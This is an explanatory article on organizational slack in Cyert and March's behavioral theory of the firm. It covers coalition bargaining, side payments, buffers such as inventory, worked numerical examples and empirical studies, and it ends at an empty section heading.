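# Organizational slack as a buffer that absorbs inconsistent demands

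## The firm as a coalition and the meaning of organizational slack

Organizational slack is the difference between the resources an organization has and the payments it must make to keep its members cooperating. Its members are everyone whose participation it needs, so a firm's members include its customers and suppliers as well as its workers, managers and owners. The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March developed the idea in the 1950s at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it its standard form in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. They were trying to describe how businesses actually make decisions when these groups make inconsistent demands. Part of their answer was that a firm with more resources than it needs can give each group enough to stay without settling whose goals come first.

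### The firm without slack

Cyert and March were arguing against the textbook economic theory that a firm behaves like one person with one aim, profit. Their Carnegie colleague Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described this "economic man" as someone who knows nearly everything relevant to the decision, has a "well-organized and stable system of preferences", and can calculate which available action best satisfies those preferences.

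Cyert and March remark that in conventional theory slack is zero, at least in equilibrium. Suppose a firm pays a supplier $10 for a part that the supplier would go on delivering at $9. The extra dollar buys nothing, so a profit maximizer would already have stopped paying it. The same goes for excess salaries and office space.

Economists knew that real firms do not look like this. In *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?*, a dissertation that traces the history of the concept, Sigerstad (2004) gives the example of Fritz Machlup, who defended profit maximization in 1946. Machlup acknowledged that firms had unused capacity and paid more than was required, and that managers kept wide safety margins in their inventories and lead times, but he saw no reason to give up the theory.

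### Good enough

Simon argued in 1957 that the human mind is very small compared with the problems that fully rational behavior would require it to solve. *Organizational Economics Within the Conversation of Strategic Management* (Mahoney, 1991) treats this idea, called bounded rationality, as the premise of the behavioral theory of the firm. A purchasing manager who needs ten thousand steel brackets, for example, cannot get a quote from every metal shop in the world, let alone work out which will still be in business in three years.

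She takes the first quote under $2 a bracket. Simon called this satisficing, which means searching until something good enough turns up and then stopping. The $2 is her aspiration level, which Simon defined as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory", as quoted in an introduction to his paper in Competition Policy International. She probably got the figure from last year's price or from what she hears a rival pays. Aspiration levels generally come from past results and comparison with others, and they shift as those change.

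Simon's example was a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both count as very satisfactory, though any seller would prefer the larger sum. But offers tend to arrive one at a time, and a seller who accepts $16,000 never learns about a later offer of $25,000. Similarly, if a firm's owners are content with a return of 8 percent when the business could earn 11, there may be nobody looking for the other three points.

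### People have goals, firms do not

A second difficulty is that people in the firm want different things, and this would remain a problem even if they could all calculate perfectly. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not", Cyert and March wrote, and they described the business firm as a coalition. They listed managers, workers, stockholders, suppliers, customers, lawyers, tax collectors and regulatory agencies among its members, and thought it impossible to draw the boundary once and for all.

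Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, separates this from Simon's concern. Simon asked how organizations can be more rational than their members, whose ability to reason is limited, while March asked why organizations are often less rational than their members. Gibbons, an economist who took March's doctoral course in 1983, thinks both happen and that working out the net effect in a given case requires both men's ideas, though he finds March's question more useful for real organizations.

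In "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" (1962), March argued that the executive is a political broker who cannot end conflict by paying the participants and having them agree on some overarching goal. He was rejecting the idea that a firm can have a single goal because its owners buy everyone else's consent. An economist might argue, for example, that wages settle workers' complaints about what the firm does, so profit becomes the goal of the whole firm.

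The trouble is that some side payments also determine what the firm will do. A side payment is anything a coalition member receives in return for cooperating, and Cyert and March's examples include money, personal treatment, authority and organization policy. A firm that keeps its best engineer by promising to go on funding her laboratory has also committed itself to the laboratory's work. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to build up strategy and organizations at the expense of finance and accounting. The dean pays the faculty no money, but the bargain gives the school a different purpose. This is why Cyert and March called side payments "the central process of goal specification".

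It is also why the usual mathematics of coalitions fits organizations badly. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides a coalition's proceeds according to what each member adds. As Gibbons explains, it assumes that members can write contracts over decisions, so they can choose the best plan first and share the proceeds afterwards. Members of organizations often cannot write such contracts, so a promise about policy both rewards a member and determines how much there is to share.

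Augier, in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, quotes Cyert and March's description of goal formation as a continuous "bargaining-learning process" that will not necessarily yield consistent goals. They said their impression was that most managers spend more time and energy on managing their own coalition than on the outside world.

### Where the idea came from

The coalition view grew out of *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) by Chester Barnard, who saw an organization as an exchange. Participants make contributions (labor, capital, purchases) and receive inducements, and the organization survives as long as the two stay in balance. Barnard already counted customers, suppliers and investors as contributors. He thought that inducements secure only limited obedience. Employees accept orders without question inside what he called a "zone of indifference", and a sensible executive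 does not issue orders that people will not obey.

Barnard's scheme explains what an organization must provide, but not what happens when it has more than that. Oliver Williamson, a Carnegie student who contributed a chapter to the 1963 book, credited the economist Melvin Reder with the idea of such a surplus. In 1947 Reder wrote about underused capacity, bloated staffs and managers who tolerated inefficiency, and he suggested comparing a firm's actual output with the most it could produce. He drew on studies from the 1930s of workers who deliberately held back output. By 1950 Simon and two co-authors had written of a "storehouse" from which an organization provides satisfactions to its members, though they had no special word for its contents.

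Cyert and March introduced the term "organizational slack" in a 1956 paper on oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. They wrote that slack arises when an organization allocates more resources than the minimum needed to maintain itself, and they saw some evidence that firms could take up this slack to reach their goals.

March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) then refined Barnard's balance. In Sigerstad's reading, the book argues that an inducement's cost to the firm and its value to the person who receives it need not share a common measure, a point that has caused difficulty ever since. A corner office takes up some of the firm's floor space, but it may be the reason the vice president who has it stays. Whether the office counts as surplus depends a good deal on who is judging.

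### The 1963 definition

Cyert and March (1963) define slack as the "difference between total resources and total necessary payments", where necessary payments are those that keep the coalition together. On the same page they also describe a "disparity" between available resources and required payments, which Suzuki, writing on slack and innovation, considers the most straightforward and neutral definition. Cyert and March then equate slack with payments to coalition members beyond what would keep the organization going.

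Their examples go group by group:

- Stockholders receive larger dividends than they would need in order to hold on to their shares.
- Customers pay lower prices than would be enough to keep them buying.
- Workers earn wages above what would keep them in the job.
- Executives enjoy perquisites, such as cars or large offices, that they would stay without.
- Parts of the firm grow without bringing in revenue to match.
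- The firm provides public services beyond those required of it.

At one time or another, they thought, nearly every participant in any organization gets something of the kind.

In practice nobody knows the minimum, because workers don't reveal the wage at which they would quit and have good reason to overstate it. The minimum can also rise. A bonus that was a pleasant surprise in its first year can be something people count on by the fourth, and some would leave if the firm withdrew it. Sigerstad observes that the slack has then become a necessary payment. The firm now has less slack, even though it pays out the same amount.

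### Payments already made, or resources in reserve

The two sentences of the 1963 definition have slightly different meanings. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm has $100 million to distribute in a year.

| Group | Needed to keep it in ($m) | Payment made ($m) | Excess ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Suppliers | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Managers | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Owners | 8 | 10 | 2 |
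| Total | 87 | 92 | 5 |

By the first sentence slack is $13 million, the $100 million of resources less the $87 million of necessary payments. By the second it is $5 million, the excess that members have actually received. The other $8 million is sitting in the bank. Write R for resources, M for necessary payments and P for the payments the firm makes, and the relation is:

R − M = (P − M) + (R − P)

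The first bracket is the excess payments, and the second is the reserve. The two definitions give the same amount only when the firm pays out everything it has.

Cyert and March used both senses of slack within a page of each other, describing it as something that absorbs surplus resources in good years and as a pool of emergency resources for bad ones. The best argument for treating these as one idea is that an excess payment is a kind of reserve, since the firm can cut it later. Cyert and March come close to saying this when they call slack a reservoir of potential economies. Sigerstad replies that this is true only of recurring payments, such as annual bonuses, because a firm can't recover money it has already spent on something like a marble lobby.

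Some reserves are themselves payments. If the head of production has insisted on 10 percent spare capacity as a condition of staying, the idle machines are part of what the firm gives her, and if she really would leave without them, they are not slack. It is also unclear what R includes. Sigerstad notes that "resources available to the organization" could mean what the firm already holds or what it could get from outside. Later writers put these outside resources in a separate category, potential slack.

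Other authors use a different minimum. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* defines slack as resources beyond the minimum necessary for the assigned tasks, which concerns production and ignores the coalition. By that definition, the production head's spare machines are slack if the firm can fill its orders without them, even if she is certain to resign when they go. This is closer to how economists tend to think about slack. The best-known example is Harvey Leibenstein's X-inefficiency (1966), the output lost because firms do not get the most from their inputs. *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* describes the resulting split, in which writers on organizations and strategy list the uses of excess resources while economists tend to call them waste. Some of that disagreement is real, but some comes from subtracting different minimums, which helps explain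 why *Modeling Organizational Slack* found the concept still ambiguous in both theory and measurement.

### Inconsistent demands and incoherent preferences

Demands are inconsistent when no course of action can fully satisfy all of them. For example, the sales department wants every product in stock, while the finance department wants as little money as possible tied up in inventory. Each department may be clear about what it wants, and the inconsistency exists only between them.

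A single decision maker has incoherent preferences when no consistent ranking of outcomes can represent its preferences or choices. The standard example is an agent who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In Cyert and March's account, a firm has no preferences of its own in any deep sense, so for a firm the term describes the pattern in its decisions.

A firm can lack a consistent ranking of its options even when every group in it has one. Suppose a firm can spend $4 million on a new product line, on modernizing its plant, or on a special dividend. Sales ranks them in that order. Production prefers the plant, then the dividend, then the product line. The owners' representatives prefer the dividend, then the product line, then the plant. If any two groups that agree can make the decision, the product line beats the plant because sales and the owners prefer it. The plant beats the dividend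 because sales and production prefer it, and the dividend beats the product line because production and the owners prefer it. The firm's choice therefore depends on which pair of options it considers last.

Most firms do not vote on their policies, but they can still commit to inconsistent ones. For example, a sales director might win a promise in March that no customer will wait more than two days for delivery, and the finance director might win one in June to cut inventory by a fifth. If both promises stand, warehouse staff buy stock or run it down depending on which director complained most recently.

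A firm can still make coherent decisions when the demands on it are inconsistent. If one owner can dictate everything, decisions follow that owner's ranking. If the groups make a permanent agreement on how much weight each one's wishes carry, and keep to it, the firm can maximize the weighted total. Cyert and March claimed that firms generally reach no such settlement, and that a theory that assumes one will describe them badly.

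In 1981, Martha Feldman and March considered whether organizations might be "systematically stupid", and suggested looking instead for reasons why fairly successful ones behave as they do. Gibbons takes up that suggestion, arguing that muddled-looking decisions may be about as good as anyone can get when people with conflicting interests cannot write complete contracts.

The cycle also does no harm until the firm has to choose. The firm in the table could pay for all three projects with its $13 million of slack, but only $8 million of that is in the bank. To fund the third project, it would have to recover most of what it overpays.

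## How excess payments and spare capacity reconcile conflicting demands

A firm with slack can satisfy groups that disagree because each group usually wants something specific and limited. A supplier, for example, wants a certain price and prompt payment, and may have no opinion on how the firm ranks suppliers' interests against those of its owners. Cyert and March therefore treated the groups' demands as constraints that a decision has to meet, rather than combining them into one goal for the firm to maximize.

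### Checking demands one by one

A firm that maximized a combined goal would have to know how much a dollar for its workers is worth compared with a dollar for its suppliers. A firm that treats demands as constraints only has to check whether it can afford them all. If each group needs some minimum payment to stay, and asks for something extra on top, the firm can satisfy everyone as long as

sum of extra requests ≤ resources − sum of minimum payments

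The right-hand side is the firm's slack. On this account, demands conflict when the firm has too few resources to meet them all, so the same demands can be compatible one year and conflict the next even if nobody has changed their mind.

Suppose a firm has resources of 100 and three groups to keep.

| Group | Minimum | Extra request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Owners | 25 | 6 | 31 |
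| Suppliers | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 19 | 99 |

The firm has slack of 20 and the extra requests total 19, so it grants all of them and has 1 left over. Its managers may disagree about whether the workers' request for 8 matters more than the suppliers' request for 5, but their disagreement doesn't change the payments.

Now suppose resources fall to 90. Slack is 10, the requests still come to 19, and the firm has to rank claims that it had never ranked before. If the requests are all-or-nothing (a pension plan, say, or a new loading dock for the suppliers' trucks), it can grant only one of them, because even the two cheapest cost 11 together. If it can grant part of a request, it needs a way to divide the 10, and there are several that sound fair:

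| Way of dividing 10 | Workers | Owners | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of each request | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Same amount for each group | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Same cut from each request | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The workers do best with equal cuts, while the owners and suppliers do best with equal amounts, so agreeing to be fair does little to reconcile their demands.

In a 1959 passage that Sigerstad quotes, Cyert and March wrote that scarcity "brings on renewed bargaining" and cuts heavily into the excess payments of better years. They added that the demands that grew most in good years do not necessarily shrink most in bad ones. For example, the workers might keep their whole 8, leaving the owners with 2 and the suppliers with nothing.

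The timing of requests starts to matter too. Pitelis (2007), in *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, lists attending to goals one after another among the main features of Cyert and March's firm. With 20 of slack, the firm can deal with the workers in March, the owners in June and the suppliers in September, and everyone gets the full amount regardless of the order. With 10, the firm's apparent priorities mostly reflect who asks first. The workers get 8 if they ask first and nothing if they ask last, since by then the suppliers have taken 5 and the owners the other 5.

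Above 99, the firm in this example doesn't have to rank the demands. Between 80 and 99 it has to choose whose extra request to leave unmet, and below 80 it has to choose which group it can do without.

### Stock, waiting time and idle machines

Resources can also reduce conflict by making departments less dependent on one another, even if nobody receives a larger payment.

Suppose a paint factory sells 100 drums a week in each of five colors, and its single production line can fill 500 drums a week. Cleaning the line between colors is slow, so the production manager wants to make one color a week in rotation. The sales manager wants to deliver any color within two days. If the factory keeps no stock, a customer who orders blue just after the blue week ends will wait about four weeks, and the sales manager will want the production manager to interrupt the current run.

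With a warehouse, the factory fills 500 drums of blue, sells 100 that week and stores the other 400 to cover the next four weeks. At the end of any week it holds 400 drums of the latest color, 300 of the one before, then 200, 100 and none, for a total of 1,000. In practice it would need more, since orders never arrive at a steady rate. Sales can now promise delivery in two days and production can keep its long runs, even though the two managers may still have opposite views on how a paint factory should operate.

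At $50 a drum, the stock ties up $50,000 that the finance manager may have wanted for something else. If the firm has plenty of cash, she may accept this. If it doesn't, the stock settles the dispute between sales and production but puts both of them in conflict with finance.

Longer lead times serve the same purpose but make customers wait. If sales quotes six weeks for every order, each order can wait until the factory next runs its color. Sales gives up speed but can promise a date it can keep, and it can reserve the warehouse stock for customers who pay extra for fast delivery.

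Idle machines are a third possibility. A small second production line that stands unused most of the week could fill rush orders with much less stock in the warehouse. A firm that has promised its sales director two-day delivery and its finance director a one-fifth cut in inventory could then keep both promises, provided it has not also promised to cut spending on machinery.

### Slack instead of coordination

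Jay Galbraith, a specialist in organization design, explained in 1973 why this kind of slack saves effort as well as preventing arguments. Departments that depend on each other must exchange information, and they need more of it when events are hard to predict. In the factory without stock, when an urgent order for blue arrives, sales must ask production to change the schedule. Production must then work out how the change affects the red and green orders, and a manager above both departments may have to decide. The firm could handle this by investing in better information systems or holding more meetings, or it could keep enough slack that urgent orders rarely disrupt the schedule.

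Galbraith thought a firm that does neither will get slack anyway, in the form of missed deadlines and overrun budgets. Sigerstad also takes from Galbraith the idea that slack can create more slack. When a department underperforms, for example, the firm may add lead time or inventory to make up for it.

Jeffrey Pfeffer connected slack with loose coupling, in which the parts of an organization are linked but can change without immediately disturbing one another. Without slack, he wrote in 1978, subunits "could not respond to their immediate environments without affecting the entire system". The paint factory's sales department can take a surprise order because the warehouse absorbs it. Without the warehouse, the production line would have to deal with the order immediately.

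This also makes the benefit hard to see. John Kmetz pointed out in 1980 that slack may be a sensible adaptation to uncertainty yet look like evidence of poor management. A visitor to the factory sees 1,000 drums of unsold paint but can't see the quarrels they prevented.

According to the sociologist Erhard Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, stockpiles, many of them unofficial, tend to build up in different parts of a factory and make each group's work less dependent on the performance of the others. They also give people leeway to negotiate. A foreman with his own supply of parts can say no to the storeroom staff, which is one reason management may want the parts back.

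Friedberg goes on to argue that just-in-time methods, which cut inventories to a minimum, improved performance at first because firms had a lot of excess to remove, but that further cuts removed useful slack and increased tension and friction inside firms. This is what the theory predicts. But Friedberg gives a general account without figures, and just-in-time management changed many other things that could have caused conflict.

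Deschaintre and Bernier-Khedache (2024) studied two French industrial companies through interviews and observation between 2012 and 2014. One, which they call WheelsCo, made steel wheels and had 18 permanent employees at the end of 2011. Its chief executive said that for two years it had employed two workers who "were not absolutely necessary". He kept them because customers expected the same level of service if orders picked up. He also thought that running with fewer people would demand too much of the others and be unhealthy in the long run. The spare labor therefore met demands from both customers and the workforce, although the company had debt to repay from his buyout.

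The other company, WeldingCo, did maintenance and construction work, mainly for the nuclear industry, and had about 1,000 full-time equivalent workers. Its strategy committee wanted to hire 200 more ahead of the work it expected. Site managers worried about having idle crews, because the way the company assessed them made labor look like an expense. The head of human resources replied that WeldingCo was already refusing orders because it had too few people. Spare workers would have made it easier to serve customers and train recruits, but the company first had to resolve another conflict, over who would bear their cost.

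### Bourgeois's four functions

By 1981 so many writers had given slack so many jobs that L. J. Bourgeois, a management researcher, sorted them into groups. In *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981), he distinguished four functions, which Sigerstad quotes in full:

- Slack is an inducement for members to stay in the organization.
- It is a resource for resolving conflict.
- It acts as a buffer in the flow of work.
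- It makes certain kinds of strategic or creative behavior easier.

Only the second function is defined in terms of conflict, but two of the others affect it. An inducement can keep people in the coalition when they lose an argument. In the three-group example, workers paid 38 might accept a policy that would have made them leave at 30. But an inducement is not always a response to conflict, since a firm whose members agreed about everything would still have to pay them enough to stay. The buffer acts before a conflict starts, by keeping sales and production from needing the same machine at the same time.

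Slack's creative function has the weakest connection to reconciling conflicting demands. It mostly concerns what managers try with money that nobody else has claimed, though spare money can also let a firm fund two rival projects without choosing between them.

Bourgeois also found writers who thought that slack promotes political behavior. This seems to contradict the claim that slack resolves conflict, but both could be true. When resources just cover the minimum payments, there is nothing to lobby for. Once groups learn that the firm has more than it needs, each has a reason to ask for some of the excess and may put a lot of effort into asking. Slack could then make people less desperate and more political. Finding out which effect is larger would require measuring slack, and Bourgeois complained that people who wrote about it usually didn't try to.

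### Where more resources do not help

The constraint account works best for demands that have a price and don't refer to anyone else, but many demands inside firms don't fit that description.

Rank is an obvious case. If two vice presidents each want to be the next chief executive, only one can get the job, however profitable the firm becomes. Pay can work the same way. If the head of sales insists on earning more than the head of production, who insists on the reverse, every raise for one creates a new demand from the other, and no amount of money satisfies both. Control over the firm is also scarce, since two families cannot each hold a majority of the votes.

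Some policies also directly contradict each other. If one group of owners wants to close the firm's weapons division on principle and another wants to expand it, more money doesn't let the firm do both. The firm may be able to compensate the losing side, but only if that side will accept something else instead, and people who object on principle may find the offer insulting.

Extra payments can also become necessary once people count on them. If that happens with all three groups in the example, the minimum needed to hold the coalition together rises to 99, and slack at resources of 100 falls from 20 to 1. If resources then drop to 90, the firm is 9 short, whereas it would have had 10 to spare had expectations not changed. So a firm that settled conflicts with permanent raises may be more vulnerable in the next bad year than one that kept the money.

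One problem with keeping the money is that people can see it. Pitelis gives the example of General Motors in 2006, which had a large, though shrinking, pile of cash. The company wanted concessions from the United Auto Workers, the main union in the American car industry, and was also dealing with workers at Delphi, a bankrupt parts supplier. The union wanted GM to spend some of the cash and stay out of bankruptcy. Pitelis concludes that the cash made the conflict harder to ease. In terms of the simple arithmetic, the groups' extra requests went up because they knew about the slack. The arithmetic assumes that requests are independent of resources, and this case shows that they are not always, though it is a single case taken from press coverage.

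Pitelis thinks the effect of slack depends on the kind of conflict a firm has. He calls a conflict antagonistic when the groups involved believe their interests are irreconcilable, and "syn-agonistic" when they have differences but share an overall objective, as top managers and large shareholders often do. A firm with antagonistic groups and weak competitors will probably spend its slack on easing the conflict. A firm whose groups share an objective and whose competitors are strong is more likely to spend it on innovation. A firm with antagonistic groups and strong competitors has to do both, and may fail. His examples of this last case are GM and state-owned airlines such as Alitalia. The airlines' slack consisted of surplus labor, which is harder to redirect than cash.

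He concedes that support for this scheme is hard to find, because as far as he knows nobody had addressed the issue before, and that slack and related concepts are hard to measure. The scheme usefully corrects the usual account by adding that slack does nothing by itself. Managers must also know which groups to satisfy and want to do so rather than spend the money on something else.

Pitelis also stresses that people cooperate for other reasons. Simon argued in a 1995 paper that employees often identify with their organization and work hard for its objectives without a matching reward. Pitelis contrasts Cyert and March with the economist Edith Penrose, whose *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) also gives excess resources a central place but contains no internal conflict. He traces this partly to her decision to study firms that grow successfully, which presumably had found some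 way to control conflict.

It is hard to test whether slack reduces conflict, because good management might produce both spare resources and contented people. Firms with more slack would then have less conflict even if the slack had no effect on it.

### Studies of firms with conflicting goals

Very few studies measure conflict itself. *Reconcilable differences*, a paper on the social and economic goals of organizations, describes even the wider literature on multiple goals as small. That literature counts two goals as conflicting when pursuing one jeopardizes the other, whether or not anyone in the firm is arguing.

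Bourgeois and Jitendra Singh addressed this more directly in a 1983 paper on slack and political behavior in top management teams, which Sigerstad credits with sorting slack by how easily a firm can recover it. The distinction could matter a good deal for politics, because executives can compete for cash in the bank, but an overstaffed department already has a head who will defend it. The first kind of slack might therefore encourage lobbying while the second discourages it, and a study that combined them could miss both effects.

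Most of the remaining evidence concerns what firms do when two goals compete for money. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve (2019) studied airlines, which can improve safety by replacing aircraft models that have poor safety records. To do so, they usually must sell the old planes at a discount and buy the new ones at a premium. The study combined fleet and accident records for airlines worldwide, counting only accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly.

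INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that less profitable airlines responded more than richer ones, even though richer airlines can better afford both goals. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent after such an accident, compared with 29 percent for those with high profits. Among airlines with similar, worse-than-average records, the less profitable ones were 50 percent more likely to sell. Less profitable airlines were also more willing to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was at its worst.

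Gaba and Greve's explanation is that an airline already losing money may not survive a safety scandal, so it puts safety first when it can't meet all its goals. This fits the constraint account's claim that scarcity forces a firm to rank its goals. It fits less well with the idea that slack lets a firm serve both goals fully, unless profitable airlines had fewer safety problems left to fix. That is possible, since more profitable airlines are generally ahead on safety, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Selling planes also raises cash, which could make a struggling airline quicker to sell a model once it has a reason to.

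A more basic problem with this test is that a year's profit doesn't measure slack. A profitable airline may already have committed every dollar, and one that is losing money may have large reserves.

According to Dawn (2015), Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied accidents at all the large commercial airlines operating in the United States from 1990 to 2007. He found that accidents were more frequent when airlines were close to their profit targets than when they were well above or well below them. BYU adds that airlines are extremely safe, so these are differences in a very small risk.

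Madsen suggests that managers near a target may focus less on safety without realizing it. The constraint account offers a similar explanation. An airline far above its target can meet both goals, and one far below will miss the target however much it saves. Spending slightly less on safety would determine whether an airline reached its target only if it was already close. But this explanation is inferred from the pattern of accidents, and the result doesn't include safety spending or any dispute about it. It also fits poorly with INSEAD Knowledge's remark that there is good evidence that safety records get worse when profits are low.

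Stevens, Moray and colleagues (2015), in *Attention allocation to multiple goals*, studied 148 for-profit social enterprises, which are companies that try to solve a social problem by running a business. They found that an enterprise's resources significantly affected how much attention it gave to its social goals relative to its economic ones. So did how strongly it held values that put other people first and how strongly it saw itself as a business. Resources therefore seem to affect the balance between competing goals, even where people have strong convictions about what the company is for.

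An enterprise's attention to its goals doesn't show how much its groups conflict. It could give more attention to its social goals and infuriate its investors, or neglect those goals without anyone objecting. To find out whether slack reduces conflict, researchers would have to ask managers, workers and owners separately what they want from the firm, record how often they block one another's plans, and track both through years when resources grow and years when they shrink.

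## How slack builds up in good times and is drawn down in bad ones

The three-group firm faced the same requests whether it had resources of 100 or 90. But over several years the requests would change, because people who see a firm prosper come to expect more from it. Cyert and March thought slack appears because these expectations take time to catch up. In the 1959 passage on renewed bargaining that Sigerstad quotes, they wrote that a firm gains resources beyond its demands when "the environment outruns aspiration-level adjustment".

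Suppose a toy maker has a hit and its income rises by a quarter in one year. Its workers judge their pay by last year's wages and by what nearby factories offer, and its owners compare this year's dividend with the last one. Neither group had planned to ask for a quarter more, and they may not do so for several years. Until then the firm has slack, even if nobody meant to create it. Cyert and March noted that some of the available resources "are simply not obtained". The toy maker, for example, may leave its price alone although shops would pay more.

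### Two ways that slack steadies a firm

In their 1963 book, Cyert and March argued that slack stabilizes a firm in both good times and bad. In good times, slack absorbs the surplus, so aspirations rise more slowly. If the toy maker spends much of its new income on larger teams and easier deadlines, its profit rises by less than its income, and the owners have less reason to expect a much bigger dividend next year. In bad times, slack is an emergency reserve that lets the firm keep meeting people's aspirations. The toy maker can leave vacancies unfilled or spend its cash, and still pay the usual dividend.

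The second effect is ordinary saving. The first is less obvious. A firm can enter a bad year facing lower demands because people never saw how well it was doing. This effect has a weakness, because a surplus hidden from one group is often visible to another. The owners may not notice that the design team has grown from six people to nine, but the designers will, and they may come to count on the extra staff.

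### An illustration with numbers

A small model can show how much each effect matters. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Let R be the firm's resources and D the total of what its groups demand, and suppose that demands close a fraction *a* of the gap each period:

next period's D = D + a × (R − D)

Demands start at 95. Resources are 120 for three periods and then drop to 100.

| Period | Resources | Demands, a = 0.3 | Surplus | Demands, a = 0.1 | Surplus |
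|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 95.00 | 25.00 | 95.00 | 25.00 |
| 2 | 120 | 102.50 | 17.50 | 97.50 | 22.50 |
| 3 | 120 | 107.75 | 12.25 | 99.75 | 20.25 |
| 4 | 100 | 111.43 | −11.43 | 101.78 | −1.78 |

The firm is about 11.4 short in the fourth period when demands adjust quickly, but only about 1.8 short when they adjust slowly. In both cases, the bad year's resources of 100 would have satisfied everyone in the first period, so the firm falls short only because people have come to expect more since then.

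Slack could explain the difference between the two cases. Suppose people raise their demands by 30 percent of the surplus they can see, but the firm absorbs two-thirds of the surplus in ways they don't notice. Their demands then rise by only 10 percent of the total surplus.

The firm with fast-rising demands can instead rely on a reserve. Its three surpluses add up to 54.75, and if it stores a quarter of that, about 13.7, it can cover the shortfall of 11.4 and have 2.3 left. But that is enough for only one bad period. If resources stay at 100, demands fall to about 108 in the fifth period, leaving a shortfall of 8, which is more than the remaining reserve. To meet every demand until expectations fall back to 100, the firm would need to store about 38 in total, or roughly 70 percent of its surpluses. The firm with slow-rising demands would need about 18, a little over a quarter of its surpluses.

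Even these figures may overstate the reserve, because people in the model lower their demands when resources fall. Someone still getting the usual bonus, paid out of savings, might see no reason to expect less. If demands stayed at 111.4, the reserve would run out in the second bad period.

### Slack in the early computer simulations

Cyert and March used computers to work out what their assumptions implied for prices and output. *Models in a behavioral theory of the firm* (Cyert, Feigenbaum and March, 1959) describes a program that represents a duopoly, a market with two sellers, and how each firm decides how much to produce and what to charge. Edward Feigenbaum presented the work to the American Economic Association in December 1958. It was his first conference paper, according to Stanford University's catalogue of his papers.

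A program of this kind has to specify what a firm does at each step, so writing one requires precision about things that a verbal theory can leave vague. Cyert and colleagues concluded from the model that researchers needed more observations of how organizations make decisions. The model therefore helped to develop the theory more than it showed that the theory was right.

Slack can affect a market through costs. Tuckman and Holmblad (1972), in *A Modified Simulation of Cyert, Feigenbaum, and March's Duopoly Model*, found that a firm whose costs rise quickly because of internal slack charges a higher price and produces less. A profit maximizer might respond to higher costs in the same way, but in the textbook case costs would rise because steel or labor had become more expensive, not because the firm had become less careful with its money.

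The 1963 book included a more general model of price and output, in which slack takes the form of unsold goods. As Sigerstad describes it, the firm tries to keep its inventory and sales within certain limits, and pressures inside the firm push them up or down. The model seems to treat any inventory above the minimum as slack, and the firm tends to add inventory until it reaches the maximum. For example, a firm with a minimum of 200 units and a maximum of 1,000 has slack of 400 when it holds 600. If customers want 300 more than it had planned to sell, it can supply them without changing production, which leaves slack of 100. This slack is narrower than the book's definition, because unsold goods can meet a surge in orders but can't pay for a raise until they are sold.

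*Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model* compares the book's description of its duopoly model with the flow charts and code, and calls the model arguably the first computational model to put organizational concepts within a substantial theory. A much later study, *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model*, ran the book's model with two firms that differed in a single routine, such as how strongly a firm reacts to pressure to increase production, or how it first adjusts its price after missing its profit goal. The more reactive firms had higher costs, partly because of slack.

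The study then compared the model's results with eight patterns that researchers had found in real oligopolies. The results were consistent with five and partly consistent with two more. That is respectable for a 1963 model, but the patterns concern how markets behave. A model could reproduce them and still be wrong about how slack builds up inside a firm, because other assumptions about costs might lead to the same prices and market shares.

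### Whether managers plan slack

Cyert and March wrote that they had seen "no significant evidence for the conscious rationalization of slack in business firms". In their account, slack is a by-product of bargaining when the firm can afford to be generous. Some of their followers were blunter, and Bourgeois quotes the phrase "Slack is not planned" from a 1971 paper by Carter.

Williamson disagreed in his chapter of the 1963 book. He argued that managers spend a firm's slack at their own discretion, and he counted dividends and funds for internal growth as such spending. In 1970 he described an optimum degree of slack, at which the benefit of a little more equals the loss. He admitted that in practice it was difficult to make distinctions finer than slack or no slack, so it isn't clear how a manager would find this optimum.

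Schiff and Lewin, who studied how managers use budgets, also thought that managers consciously bargain for slack. According to a 1971 study by Wolf, Sigerstad's source for their position, managers do so to avoid uncertainty and satisfy personal goals. Schiff and Lewin added that firms both accumulate and spend slack in good times. If so, even a prosperous firm may have little slack saved when conditions get worse.

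Sigerstad sides with them, arguing that people are unlikely to bargain for overpayments without planning for them to be overpayments, but people could easily do so. A worker who asks for a raise usually thinks she deserves it, and she may not know the lowest wage at which she would stay. Her manager might grant the raise to avoid an argument. If the managers of fifty other people do the same, nobody has to plan the total overpayment, even though someone planned each raise.

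Onsi pointed out in 1973 that inaccurate budget forecasts can also create slack unintentionally, and that some slack goes undetected until it shows up later as lower costs. For example, a department might budget for ten people to install a new billing system and discover that it needs only eight. Senior managers, who see only the final figure, could not tell this from deliberate padding. The dispute is therefore hard to settle by looking at how much slack a firm has.

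Wolf tried to test whether a firm's slack grows and shrinks with the resources coming in. He measured those resources by operating profit, and slack by selling, general and administrative costs, such as sales staff and head offices. He found no evidence that slack rose and fell with profit. Slack tended to grow in prosperous times but was fairly inflexible, and he concluded that managers determined its level in firms of all sizes.

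His result is a problem for the idea that firms automatically build up slack in good years and draw it down in bad ones. It is weaker evidence that managers plan slack, since a head office might stay large in a bad year because its staff resist cuts or because ending leases and contracts takes time. The measures also make a connection harder to find, because operating profit is normally calculated after subtracting administrative costs. If firms hired more head office staff in good years, the expense would lower their profit and partly hide the pattern.

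### Rich and lean environments

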